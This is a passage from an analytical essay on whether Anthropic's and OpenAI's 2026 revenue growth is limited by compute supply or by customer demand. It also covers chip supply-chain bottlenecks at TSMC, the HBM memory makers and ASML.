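| 2027 | low double digits (planned) | 7 to 8 | about 7 | 9.5 |
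| 2028 | | | | over 15 |
| 2030 | 30 (planned) | | | |

OpenAI wrote its memo to make Anthropic look small, but its estimate agrees with what people close to Anthropic said seven months later. Measured AI's figures for 2026 and 2027 are about 35% to 45% higher, perhaps partly because they count all the power a site draws rather than only its usable compute. Parekh describes a planned Anthropic site in Louisiana that will draw 330 megawatts from the grid to deliver 245 megawatts of usable compute. At that ratio, Measured AI's 5 and 9.5 gigawatts would be about 3.7 and 7.1 gigawatts of usable compute. But the two series agree on 2025, so this difference in definition can't explain the whole gap.

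According to people who know its plans, Anthropic's power capacity will grow about 2.5-fold in 2026 and double in 2027. Its compute would grow faster, because newer chips do more calculation per watt. OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled each year while its compute quadrupled, a gain of about a third. With the same gain, Anthropic's compute would grow about 3.3-fold in 2026 and 2.7-fold in 2027. That is very close to the "roughly triple" that Daniel assumed, and about as fast as the world's compute has been growing. Anthropic would therefore gain little or no share of world compute in 2027, even though others would still hold most of it. For its revenue to grow tenfold that year, revenue per unit of compute would have to rise 3.7-fold.

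Anthropic's contracts imply about the same pace. It owes about $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, most of it for compute and infrastructure, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B*. In the third quarter it spent roughly $9.9 billion on compute, or $39 billion a year, judging by the revenue per compute dollar in Business Today's *Anthropic's $1.4 trillion IPO faces a $901 billion question*. The coming year's bill is about 1.8 times that, which is what Anthropic would pay if its spending grew at a constant rate and tripled over the year. Anthropic can still buy more at short notice, so the contracted amount is closer to a minimum than a forecast.

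The research firm 22V Research pieced together Anthropic's announced deals. *Anthropic: Leadership and Scale* (Peterson, 2026) puts the company's capacity at 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 and more than 30 by the end of the decade, which is about a doubling every year. Peterson also estimates that Anthropic would take in a little over $200 billion a year if 7 gigawatts ran 60% of the time, half of that compute was sold to customers, and the price was $1 per million tokens. That is about four times the revenue it will book in 2026, and it assumes that the price per token falls by more than 40% while newer chips produce more tokens per watt.

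Anthropic's own expectations were lower still. Parekh reports that the company projected revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, which would be slightly less than a doubling each year after 2026. The projection may already be out of date, since the run-rate passed $80 billion in October.

OpenAI is the best example of revenue growing in step with compute. Its revenue was $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, or about $10 billion for each gigawatt of compute in all three years. The Decoder reported that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said the company firmly believed it could have grown faster with more compute, though it was raising money to buy compute at the time. The figures don't show whether she was right. Revenue also pays for compute, so the two would rise together even if customer demand set the pace.

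Anthropic broke the pattern in 2026. Its revenue run-rate rose from about $6 billion per gigawatt at the end of 2025 to about $23 billion in October, if its capacity had reached 3.5 gigawatts by then.

### The shortage of spring 2026

Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth, but in the first quarter it grew at an annualised rate of 80-fold and ran short of compute almost at once. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that Anthropic capped usage at peak hours and that paying customers ran into limits and outages. OpenAI took the opportunity to announce that it would double its own limits. Amodei had signalled that he would rather lose some customers temporarily than buy too much compute.

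Bugs also caused some of the trouble. *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic traced several weeks of poor performance in Claude Code, its coding agent, to three bugs that its internal tests had missed. Some users were cancelling their subscriptions over performance by then, so not every lost customer is evidence of a shortage.

In May Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI had built for its own models, although Musk had publicly attacked Anthropic as recently as February. The deal brought in more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia chips within a month, about a fifth of the capacity that OpenAI thought Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits on Claude Code for its paid plans and dropped the peak-hour reductions for individual subscribers. It couldn't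 wait for its other contracts, because most of that capacity wasn't due until late 2026 or 2027, according to VentureBeat.

xAI could spare the chips because its own chatbot, Grok, had never attracted enough users to fill them. One participant in the debate over Larsen's argument had noted that if Anthropic's revenue kept outrunning its rivals', they would make more money by renting their chips to Anthropic than by using them. Colossus 1 is an early example. A lab with high revenue per unit of compute can therefore buy its way to a larger share of the world's supply faster than its original orders would allow, though at a price. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of a second site, Epoch AI reports, more than it had spent on compute in the whole of 2025.

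Anthropic surely lost some sales to the shortage, but its run-rate still more than tripled during it. A company short of compute can move it to the customers who pay most. Anthropic limited free use and raised some prices, according to The Indian Express, and both steps increase revenue per unit of compute. So in the short run, a fixed supply limits revenue much less than Daniel's argument suggests. Once a company has cut its free and low-priced use, though, it needs more chips or higher prices to keep increasing revenue.

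The shortage didn't end in the spring. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more demand than it could meet. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, about half of its estimated compute spending, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). In November the research firm Futurum found that 62% of companies using Claude had had work slowed or blocked by usage limits in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini, as Nick Patience reported. AI companies also use these limits to sell more expensive plans, so some customers would hit them even if compute were plentiful. The gap between Claude and its rivals is therefore better evidence of a shortage than the 62% alone.

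The newest capacity is also the least secure. Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX, which took over xAI in February 2026, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is delivered. That is almost as much as Anthropic spent per month on all its compute in the third quarter. From early 2027, either company can end the contracts on 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors points out that much of the replacement capacity will not have arrived by then.

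A shortage of compute alone doesn't explain the slowdown in the third quarter. Anthropic's compute spending rose by more than 70% from the second quarter, based on ratios in Business Today, while its revenue rose by 47%. If customers had been waiting for every extra chip, revenue should have kept up better. Part of the difference is that short-term compute costs more per unit, and some of the new capacity may have gone to training. But Anthropic also cut prices on new models in the same months, which is odd for a company that can't meet demand. Anthropic says the cuts partly passed on savings from more efficient models. They would also make sense if some customers had begun to resist the old prices.

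## The case that customer demand will slow first

An October article in The Economist, republished in Hindustan Times (2026), attributed part of Anthropic's third-quarter slowdown to its customers. Meta and Microsoft had spent billions of dollars on Claude and were now pushing their staff towards in-house alternatives. Daily use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had risen tenfold since early August. After a short craze for "tokenmaxxing", or using as much AI as possible, companies of all kinds had begun to limit their engineers' AI spending.

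Eric Glyman is co-chief executive of Ramp, a corporate card company that tracks payments by more than 70,000 American businesses. He thinks models are now good enough for much of the work that businesses buy them for, according to Freedom Bunker's *It's Very Clear In The Data* (2026). He said that if a job needs an IQ of 120, each improvement up to that level is worth a great deal, but going from 120 to 150 is worth little. A customer whose model can already do the accounts will look for a cheaper one that does them equally well. Revenue could then stall even if chips were plentiful, because better models would no longer bring in more money and rivals would undercut each other on the price of adequate ones.

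Glyman added that a new family of models could change this. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge was more pessimistic after Anthropic's third-quarter figures leaked. It argued that Anthropic's exponential growth was turning into an S-curve, and that the company's next model would not restart that growth unless it made new uses possible.

### Who is left to spend more

Revenue can grow tenfold through more customers or more spending by each one, and the AI companies are running out of new customers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. By September 2026 OpenAI had 1.2 billion users across all its products, at most 1.5 times as many. Ten times 1.2 billion is more than the world's population. If the number of users grows by another 50% next year, revenue per user would have to rise 6.7-fold for total revenue to grow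 tenfold. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was almost three times that of a year earlier, so revenue per user only about doubled over the past year.

Most of these people pay nothing, and advertising is the obvious way to earn money from them. OpenAI's advertising business recently reached $3 billion a year, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). That is less than $3 a year for each of the roughly 1.1 billion users who don't subscribe.

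Business adoption of AI is closer to saturation than business spending suggests. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports that, among the firms Ramp tracks, the share paying Anthropic rose from 16.6% to 44.8% in the year to October 2026, while OpenAI's share stayed at 40.6%. If every firm on Ramp became an Anthropic customer, Anthropic's customer count there would rise only 2.2-fold. The share paying for any AI product was 55.9% in September, up less than a percentage point in a month. Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026) quotes Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, as writing that it felt like "the top of the S-curve".

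That leaves spending per customer, most of which comes from a few firms. One percent of businesses account for 80% of Ramp customers' spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). The median firm in that top 1% spent $10,200 per employee in October, equivalent to about $122,000 a year, which is well above the average American salary. Ten times as much would be $1.2 million per employee a year. If these firms stopped increasing their spending, all the others would have to spend 46 times as much as they do now for the total to grow tenfold.

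The other firms have plenty of room to spend more, at least in theory. The median firm on Ramp spent $16.32 per employee in October, while the median firm in the top 10% spent $801. UA.News' *Spending on AI tokens rose only 1.5% in August–September* reports that Kharazian doubts that all industries will catch up with the top 1%, since a medical office or a car dealership may have no use for coding agents. Engineering teams still accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department, and their spending was below its summer peak.

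Ramp also found one fast-growing use outside engineering. Customer support rose from 0.8% of classified spending in June to 13.3% in October. This is better evidence for a market beyond coding than the case studies in Anthropic's prospectus, though Ramp expects support teams to choose fast, cheap models over the most expensive ones.

### Anthropic's customers

Anthropic's own customer figures look much healthier. Financial Express reports that the number of customers who had spent at least $100,000 in the previous twelve months rose from about 950 in September 2025 to 11,900 a year later, and that about 250 of those had spent at least $10 million. According to a 2026 profile of Anthropic by the research firm Sacra, the 11,900 customers brought in $26.1 billion, or 74% of the company's revenue for the period, and about 40 million smaller customers brought in the rest.

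The rise in the number of large customers partly double-counts the growth in existing customers' spending. Existing customers spent about nine times as much as a year earlier, so a company that had spent $12,000 would typically have crossed the $100,000 line without Anthropic winning anyone new. Both measures also cover twelve months that include the two fastest quarters on record. They show that customers spent far more in 2026 than in 2025, but not whether spending was still rising in September.

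Anthropic depends less on its largest customers than it did. Two customers accounted for nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue, according to a Reuters report that Freedom Bunker cites. They were probably Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two coding tools that run on Claude and other models. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer exceeded 10% of revenue, and the five largest together made up about 25%. Cursor has since built its own model on top of one from the Chinese company Moonshot, which shows how a large customer can start to buy less.

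Anthropic estimates that customers who break its usage policy or commercial terms contributed another 5% to 7% of revenue in the same nine months. It could lose that revenue, about $2 billion, by enforcing its rules. But growth at the third quarter's pace would replace it in two weeks.

A bigger risk is how easily customers can leave. Many can cut their usage or end their contracts with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic, however, must pay for much of its compute whether it uses it or not. At the end of September, customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases, less than one quarter's revenue. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who commit to minimum spending over several years. Kharazian thinks such deals may lower prices without increasing usage, because customers rarely commit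 to spending more than they already do.

### Spending caps and cheaper tokens

Companies began to complain about AI bills well before the third quarter. In June, on the day Anthropic confidentially filed its first paperwork for a share sale, Altman called corporate concern about cost the fairest criticism of AI so far, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). By the autumn, companies were giving employees budgets and sending some requests to cheaper models. Kharazian's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that some had set company-wide defaults that steer staff away from the most expensive ones. Frontier models' share of tokens on Ramp fell to 45% from a peak of 53% in August.

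AI companies had long assumed that cheaper tokens would bring in more money overall. The idea comes from the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. Economists measure the effect as the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. A price cut increases total spending if the elasticity is above one, leaves it unchanged if the elasticity is exactly one, and reduces it if the elasticity is below one.

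Ramp's autumn figures put the elasticity close to one. Its customers' spending on tokens rose 42% in July but only 1.5% over August and September together. In October spending rose 1.65% while the average price per million tokens fell 21%, so token use must have grown by about 29%.

Falling prices make tenfold growth in spending far harder. Spending has to rise 21% a month to grow tenfold in a year. If prices also fall 21% a month, token use has to rise 53% a month, or about 170-fold over the year. *From Bad To Worse* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs, which is optimistic about AI agents, expects token use to rise about 30-fold by 2030, or a little over twofold a year counting from 2026.

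Prices are probably not falling steadily at October's rate, though. OpenAI had just halved what it charged software developers for two GPT-6 models, and Anthropic had cut the prices of two of its own. The average price also falls when customers switch to cheaper models, even if no company changes its prices.

The investor Paul Kedrosky sees the same stall in data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Kedrosky (2026) writes in *Chart of the Day* that spending on tokens is flat and price elasticity is approaching zero. These claims conflict if prices are falling, because spending would fall as fast as prices if elasticity were zero. Flat spending implies an elasticity of about one, which is bad for revenue growth but is not a collapse in demand.

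Over a longer period, the comparison is more favourable to the AI companies. Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, found that the companies in Ramp's data had increased their token use 11.1-fold and their spending 4.7-fold, while Anthropic's prospectus showed sales up 13.6-fold. So cheaper tokens increased revenue until recently, and Ramp's customers are not typical of Anthropic's.

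Ramp's data and Anthropic's revenue have continued to diverge this autumn. Ramp's customers spent 13% less on Anthropic's tokens in September and 0.5% more in October, while Anthropic's revenue run-rate rose by 9% over August and September and by 14% in October. Ramp probably misses much of what large companies buy through cloud providers, which brought in almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year. Its data is good evidence that startups and technology firms have become careful with money, but weak evidence about Anthropic's total sales.

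Kharazian and his colleague Ryan Stevens concluded that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. That would tie demand to the number of people at work, a limit that agents working without supervision were expected to remove. They compared AI use on different days of the week, since unsupervised agents can run on Sundays as easily as on weekdays. Sunday's share of weekly tokens was 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 and 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its 6.5% share of card payments.

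The fall in Sunday's share is harder to interpret than its current level. If agents worked evenly through the week and all other use followed card payments, the 9.8% share in late 2025 would mean that agents used about 40% of all tokens, which is hard to believe. Developers working at weekends probably raised Sunday's share then, and ordinary office workers have since lowered it.

### Why growth fell from 144% to 47%

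Some of the demand-side causes proposed for Anthropic's slowdown are too small to explain much of it. The price cuts lowered its growth by about five percentage points. OpenAI's gains had a larger effect. OpenAI's revenue grew 18% in the second quarter and 49% in the third, and if growth had stayed at 18%, it would have taken in about $2.1 billion less. Even if all of that money had gone to Anthropic instead, Anthropic would have grown by 65%, or by 70% without the price cuts as well. On that assumption, the two causes together explain 23 of the 97 points by which its growth fell. Anthropic may have lost somewhat more than OpenAI gained, because a token costs less at OpenAI, but not nearly enough to explain the rest.

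Some of OpenAI's gains came from the poor reception of Anthropic's models. Mowshowitz writes that people disliked three successive versions of Opus, that Anthropic's stronger model, Fable, had problems over retaining customers' data, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that AI use dips in the summer, but the timing doesn't fit very well. Spending on Ramp jumped in July, and Anthropic's slowest month was September, when people were back at work. In 2025, Anthropic's revenue grew faster in the third quarter than in the fourth.

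The largest customers look like a more important cause. According to Sacra's figures, Anthropic's top five customers provided about 25% of its revenue over nine months ($8.3 billion), but only 21% in the third quarter ($3.6 billion). That leaves $4.7 billion for the first half of the year, or 29% of revenue in that period. If their share was also 29% in the second quarter, their spending grew only about 6% in the third, while other customers' spending grew about 60%. The estimate is rough, because the percentages are rounded and the share may already have been falling in the spring. But it fits the report that Meta and Microsoft were moving their staff to other tools.

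Even 60% growth is much slower than 144%, so most of the slowdown came from the wider customer base. The end of tokenmaxxing probably explains part of it. Customers who tried everything without limits in the spring could not repeat that jump in usage, and budgets stopped many of them from trying. If so, the second quarter was unusual and the third was closer to normal.

However, Anthropic claimed in its prospectus that it had more demand than it could meet. Its spending supports the claim, since it would hardly have bought so much expensive short-term compute while its chips stood idle.

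The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic sells in two ways. Subscribers pay a fixed fee, so an extra request costs them nothing until they reach their limit, and they will always want more than the company can afford to serve. Businesses on metered plans pay for every token and decide how much to use. Metered sales make up 79% of revenue, and a company short of chips would serve those customers first. So subscribers could be hitting their limits every day while metered customers chose to use less. I think this is the most likely explanation for the third quarter, though outages in the spring affected both groups and Anthropic doesn't publish how much metered demand it turned away.

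### The fourth quarter so far

OpenAI's recent results more clearly support the view that demand is the limit. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its own forecast for the quarter. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that the main cause was the lacklustre launch of GPT-6.2, and that consumers and businesses had not increased their spending as much as the company expected. A shortage of chips doesn't explain why sales surged after GPT-6 came out in September but stayed flat after the next release a few weeks later.

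Ramp's price data fit the same account. Its customers paid OpenAI about $1.00 per million tokens in July and $0.42 by early December, while their use of OpenAI's models had slipped from its September peak. Freedom Bunker multiplies price by usage and estimates that their spending fell by about half in ten weeks. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Ramp's own figure for October, when token spending on OpenAI rose 2.1%, and with OpenAI's total revenue, which did not fall.

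Anthropic has published only one figure for the quarter, the October run-rate of $81 billion. In September, investors expected more than $100 billion by the end of the year, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic races towards $100 billion revenue pace as potential November IPO approaches* (2026). They later cut that forecast to about $74 billion, according to PYMNTS (2026), and Anthropic beat it two months early. To reach $100 billion by the end of the year, the run-rate has to grow by 11% a month in November and December, slightly less than it grew in October.

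October's rise could have come from new compute or from customers returning to Claude, and some evidence supports the second explanation. In OpenRouter data that the Journal charted, OpenAI's share of what businesses spend on OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% in the weeks after GPT-6 came out, then fell back to the mid-30s. Customers who can switch that quickly will follow whichever company has the better or cheaper model. Their switching mostly moves revenue from one company to the other and adds little to the total.

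If OpenAI's revenue was flat throughout October, the two companies' combined run-rate rose 8% that month, from $121 billion to $131 billion. At that pace it would grow about 2.6-fold in a year, roughly the rate at which OpenAI hopes to grow. OpenAI has told investors to expect about $105 billion of revenue in 2027, three times what it expects for 2026. To reach that, its run-rate would have to average more than twice its November level throughout 2027.

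## How fast the supply of AI chips can grow

Chipmakers saw no sign of weaker demand in the autumn of 2026, while businesses were capping their AI budgets. In late October, the South Korean memory maker SK hynix told investors that it had effectively sold all its output through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). If the labs' customers start spending faster again, growth will depend on how quickly a few companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands can add factories and machines.

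### Spending, value and the stock of chips

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of compute tripled in 2025, while sales of new compute grew 2.7-fold, from about 5 million H100-equivalents in 2024 to about 13 million. Two-thirds of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 were therefore less than a year old. To keep tripling the stock, chipmakers have to triple their sales every year, and in 2025 they fell slightly short.

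Hyperscalers have increased their capital spending by about 70% a year and expect similar growth in 2026. AI chips have historically delivered about 30% more calculation per dollar each year. Together, these trends suggest that buyers will get about 2.2 times (1.7 × 1.3) as much new compute each year as the year before. Epoch AI puts the range at two to three times. Growth in 2025 was near the top of that range, probably because chips took a larger share of capital spending or improved by more than the usual 30%.

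If sales grow 2.2x a year, the stock grows 2.5x in 2026 and a little more slowly each year after that, approaching 2.2x by 2030. These rates are well below the threefold growth of 2025. The projection assumes that chipmakers can make everything the money would buy.

### What goes into a gigawatt of chips

An AI chip is an assembly of several chips. Companies such as Nvidia, Google and Amazon design the processors, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of them. It prints the circuits in dozens of layers on thin discs of silicon called wafers. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the wafer with light. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. Memory companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply the processor with data. Finally,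 TSMC joins processors and memory into one unit, a step called advanced packaging.

Dylan Patel founded SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chip factories and data centres. In March 2026 he was the guest of Dwarkesh Patel, who is no relation, on the podcast episode *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. He worked out what it takes to make one gigawatt of Rubin chips, Nvidia's newest generation. The recipe is about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre chips, 6,000 wafers of 5-nanometre chips and 170,000 wafers of memory. (The nanometre labels are names for generations of technology, and smaller numbers are newer.)

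Each 3-nanometre wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, so those wafers need 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. By his estimate, a machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it makes roughly 590,000 passes a year. About three and a half EUV machines are therefore enough for a gigawatt of AI chips each year.

### Advanced wafers

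TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips, rose 20% in the second quarter of 2026, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). It rose another 22% in the third, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. At that pace it would double in a year. Analysts expect TSMC to grow mainly by making more wafers rather than charging more for them, S&P Global (2026) reports, so its revenue is a fair guide to output.

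TSMC's forecasts are lower. It expects total revenue to grow 44% in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). In January it forecast that revenue from AI chips would grow by a mid-to-high 50s percentage a year over five years. When an analyst asked for an update in July, chairman C.C. Wei refused to give a number and said only that it was "stronger and stronger and stronger".

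Dylan Patel says a chip factory, or fab, takes two to three years to build, so almost every fab that will produce chips before late 2028 is already under construction. TSMC is building about 20 fabs, up from four or five at a time in the past, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. New 3-nanometre fabs will open in Tainan, Taiwan, in the first half of 2027 and in Arizona in the third quarter, followed by one more in each of Tainan and Japan in 2028, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意*. TSMC also plans to more than double its 2-nanometre capacity in 2027, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). Developing a new generation of chipmaking technology and bringing it to volume production takes five to seven years.

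TSMC can spend more, but that doesn't shorten these times much. It raised its 2026 capital budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, and analysts expect $75 billion to $90 billion in 2027. In September Hou Yung-ching, a senior vice-president, said TSMC needed 1.9 times as much equipment as it had estimated in late 2025. He called a shortage of construction workers in Taiwan and the United States the biggest obstacle to expansion, according to SBS's *TSMC "AI 수요 폭발로 전세계 20개 팹 건설…그래도 부족"* (2026).

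Buyers who order late get very little extra supply. According to Dylan Patel, who pieced this example together from supply-chain data, Google sold about a million of its own AI chips to Anthropic in 2025, and then demand for its Gemini models jumped. When Google asked TSMC for more chips, TSMC said it could supply perhaps 5% to 10% more in 2026 and that any further increase would have to wait until 2027.

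TSMC can also find capacity by making fewer chips for other products. It is converting some 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre production, and Apple is moving its phone chips from 3 to 2 nanometres, which frees 3-nanometre capacity for AI. But smartphones now account for only 21% of TSMC's revenue, while high-performance computing accounts for 68%. Even if TSMC stopped making phone chips entirely and used the capacity for high-performance computing, that would be a one-time increase of less than a third.

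Wei told analysts in July that every customer tells him the truth about its needs, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because every chief executive plans to win. TSMC therefore checks the progress of data centres itself, to make sure its chips will not end up in storage.

### Packaging

TSMC joins AI processors to their memory with a packaging technique called CoWoS, for "chip on wafer on substrate". In July Wei said packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth. He welcomed a rival technique, EMIB-T, because customers who packaged their chips elsewhere could buy more wafers from TSMC. In October he said CoWoS was still in short supply, although TSMC adds a lot of capacity every year.

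TSMC expects its advanced packaging capacity to grow 80% in 2027, according to DonanımHaber's *TSMC, 2 nm'de gaza basıyor* (2026). If each package also delivers a third more compute, the industry could ship about 2.4 times as much compute in 2027 as in 2026, slightly more than the spending trend implies. Packaging is the easiest part of the chain to expand. Dylan Patel describes it as much simpler than making the chips, with shorter lead times.

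### High-bandwidth memory

SK hynix, Samsung and Micron are the only three companies that make HBM. SK hynix has almost half the market and says demand for its HBM is twice what it can deliver, according to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026). SK hynix (2026) expects the wider memory shortage to last through 2030 because new factories take a long time to build. It has signed long-term contracts with 14 large customers for more than half its 2027 and 2028 capacity.

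SK hynix's results support the claim, though the company benefits when customers fear a shortage and sign long contracts at high prices. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than four times that of a year earlier, and its operating profit was 80% of revenue. Samsung forecast that its third-quarter operating profit would rise more than 780%, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026).

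Most of that growth came from higher prices. SK hynix's revenue rose 32% from the second quarter to the third, while its prices for DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM, rose by a high-20s percentage, according to Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026). That leaves little room for growth in the volume sold. However, SK hynix expects to sell about 25% more DRAM in the fourth quarter and plans to have its M15X plant fully running by the end of the year. The first phase of its much larger site at Yongin will start up in 2027, according to ABC Color's *SK hynix registra un beneficio neto récord en el tercer trimestre* (2026).

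Memory makers are short of factories because they lost money in 2023 and stopped building them. Dylan Patel expected no significant new memory factories until late 2027 or 2028. In the meantime, the companies are increasing output at existing sites, and Micron has bought a Taiwanese factory that made older kinds of chip.

AI companies can't easily replace HBM with ordinary DRAM. Switching would let the same factories make far more memory, because HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area per bit. But a processor's edge has room for only a few connections, and a stack of HBM moves about 2.5 terabytes a second through a space where ordinary DRAM would move 64 to 128 gigabytes. With ordinary DRAM, the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data. AI companies could accept slower answers on long tasks, but Dylan Patel thinks few customers want them.

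AI can draw more on other products' supply of memory than of processors. Phones, PCs and other consumer devices still took more than half of the world's memory when he spoke. As prices rise, people buy fewer of these devices, which frees memory for AI. SemiAnalysis projected that smartphone sales would fall from 1.1 billion a year to about 800 million in 2026 and 500 to 600 million in 2027.

Rising memory prices also reduce the 30% annual gain in compute per dollar behind the 2.2x estimate. Dylan Patel estimated that memory would account for about 30% of the largest technology companies' capital spending in 2026, and he expected its price to double or triple again. If the price only doubled, the same equipment would cost 30% more, cancelling a normal year's gain. Hyperscalers that spent 70% more would then get only 70% more compute.

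### ASML's machines

ASML shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025 and expects to make about 65 in 2026. ASML (2026) plans to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and is studying another 30% for 2028, which would allow about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) reports that by October ASML expected to fall short of demand in both years despite these increases, and that customers were asking about deliveries in 2030.

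Each machine costs $300 million to $400 million. It contains about 18 mirrors, which the German company Carl Zeiss makes in small numbers with a highly specialised workforce. ASML spends many months assembling and testing each machine in the Netherlands, taking it apart, flying it to the customer and rebuilding it there. The supply chain includes more than 10,000 companies, and Dylan Patel doubts that it could speed up quickly even if ASML asked.

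He forecast in March that ASML would make about 80 machines in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by 2030. Four months later, ASML was planning to reach that level two years sooner. ASML could charge more to expand faster, because the three and a half machines needed to make the chips for a gigawatt of AI compute cost about $1.2 billion, out of a total of about $50 billion. Doubling the price of the machines would raise the cost of AI compute by only about 2%.

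Chipmakers can also process more wafers with each machine. ASML's next model, due in early 2027, will process up to 260 wafers an hour instead of 230, and ASML sells upgrades for machines already in use.

### Which part runs short first

Wei, SK hynix and Dylan Patel name different bottlenecks partly because they are talking about different years. Packaging was holding back TSMC's customers in mid-2026. Patel thought the tightest limit for 2026 and 2027 was clean rooms, the dust-free halls where chipmakers install their machines, because memory companies had built so few. He expects EUV machines to become the tightest limit by 2028 or 2029, once the new clean rooms are ready.

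Dylan Patel doesn't think American power will be the main limit. Companies can build a data centre in less than a year, and Amazon has done it in eight months, while a fab takes two to three years. Wei, of TSMC, also said in October that the hyperscalers were well prepared, after the company sent staff to the United States to check whether their buildings and electricity would be ready for its chips. But Patel acknowledged that late data centres had kept some cloud companies from delivering all the capacity they had promised.

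Dwarkesh Patel asked whether chipmakers could get round a shortage of EUV machines by returning to 7-nanometre fabs, which need few or none. He found that Nvidia's later B100 was only about three times as fast as its 7-nanometre A100 at the same kind of calculation.

Dylan Patel replied that the gap between weaker and stronger chips is wider than their raw speeds suggest. Large models run across many chips, and moving data between chips is far slower than moving it within one, so systems built from weaker chips lose more time. He said Nvidia's Blackwell chips are about 20 times as fast as the older H100 generation when serving some Chinese models at high speed. But both generations use about the same manufacturing technology, so his example mostly shows how much design improvements can achieve without newer fabs. He accepted that companies might make new designs in old fabs if compute became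 valuable enough. Those chips would cost more and use more power, and for now they are a fallback.

### What it costs to rent a chip

When new chips are plentiful, old ones lose value quickly. Dylan Patel estimates that an H100 costs its owner about $1.40 an hour over five years, and that it rented for about $2 an hour in 2024. Nvidia's newer chips do several times as much work, and their prices have risen by a smaller factor. If customers could buy as many of these as they wanted, he calculated, an H100 would rent for about $1 an hour in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027. But he had seen AI labs sign two- to three-year contracts for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour.

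He attributes this to the revenue that better models can bring in on the same chips. While newer chips are scarce, that revenue matters more than their price. An H100 also produces more tokens with a recent model, such as GPT-5.4, than it could with GPT-4.

The $2.40 is the highest price he had seen, from contracts he didn't identify, and his firm sells this kind of data. Epoch AI gave a broader figure in May, reporting that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen about 30% in 2026. It thought the most likely cause was buying by Anthropic and OpenAI. A price rise on ageing equipment is hard to explain without a shortage. But both figures date from the spring boom in coding agents, so they are weak evidence about supply in the autumn, when many customers were cutting back.

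Rising rents affect some labs more than others. Most compute is on long contracts at older prices, so a lab that signed early keeps its low price, while a lab that needs more compute at short notice pays the current, higher price. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, has more than 98% of its capacity on contracts longer than three years.

### Power without chips: China

China has plenty of electricity but too few advanced chips. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips do less computing per watt.

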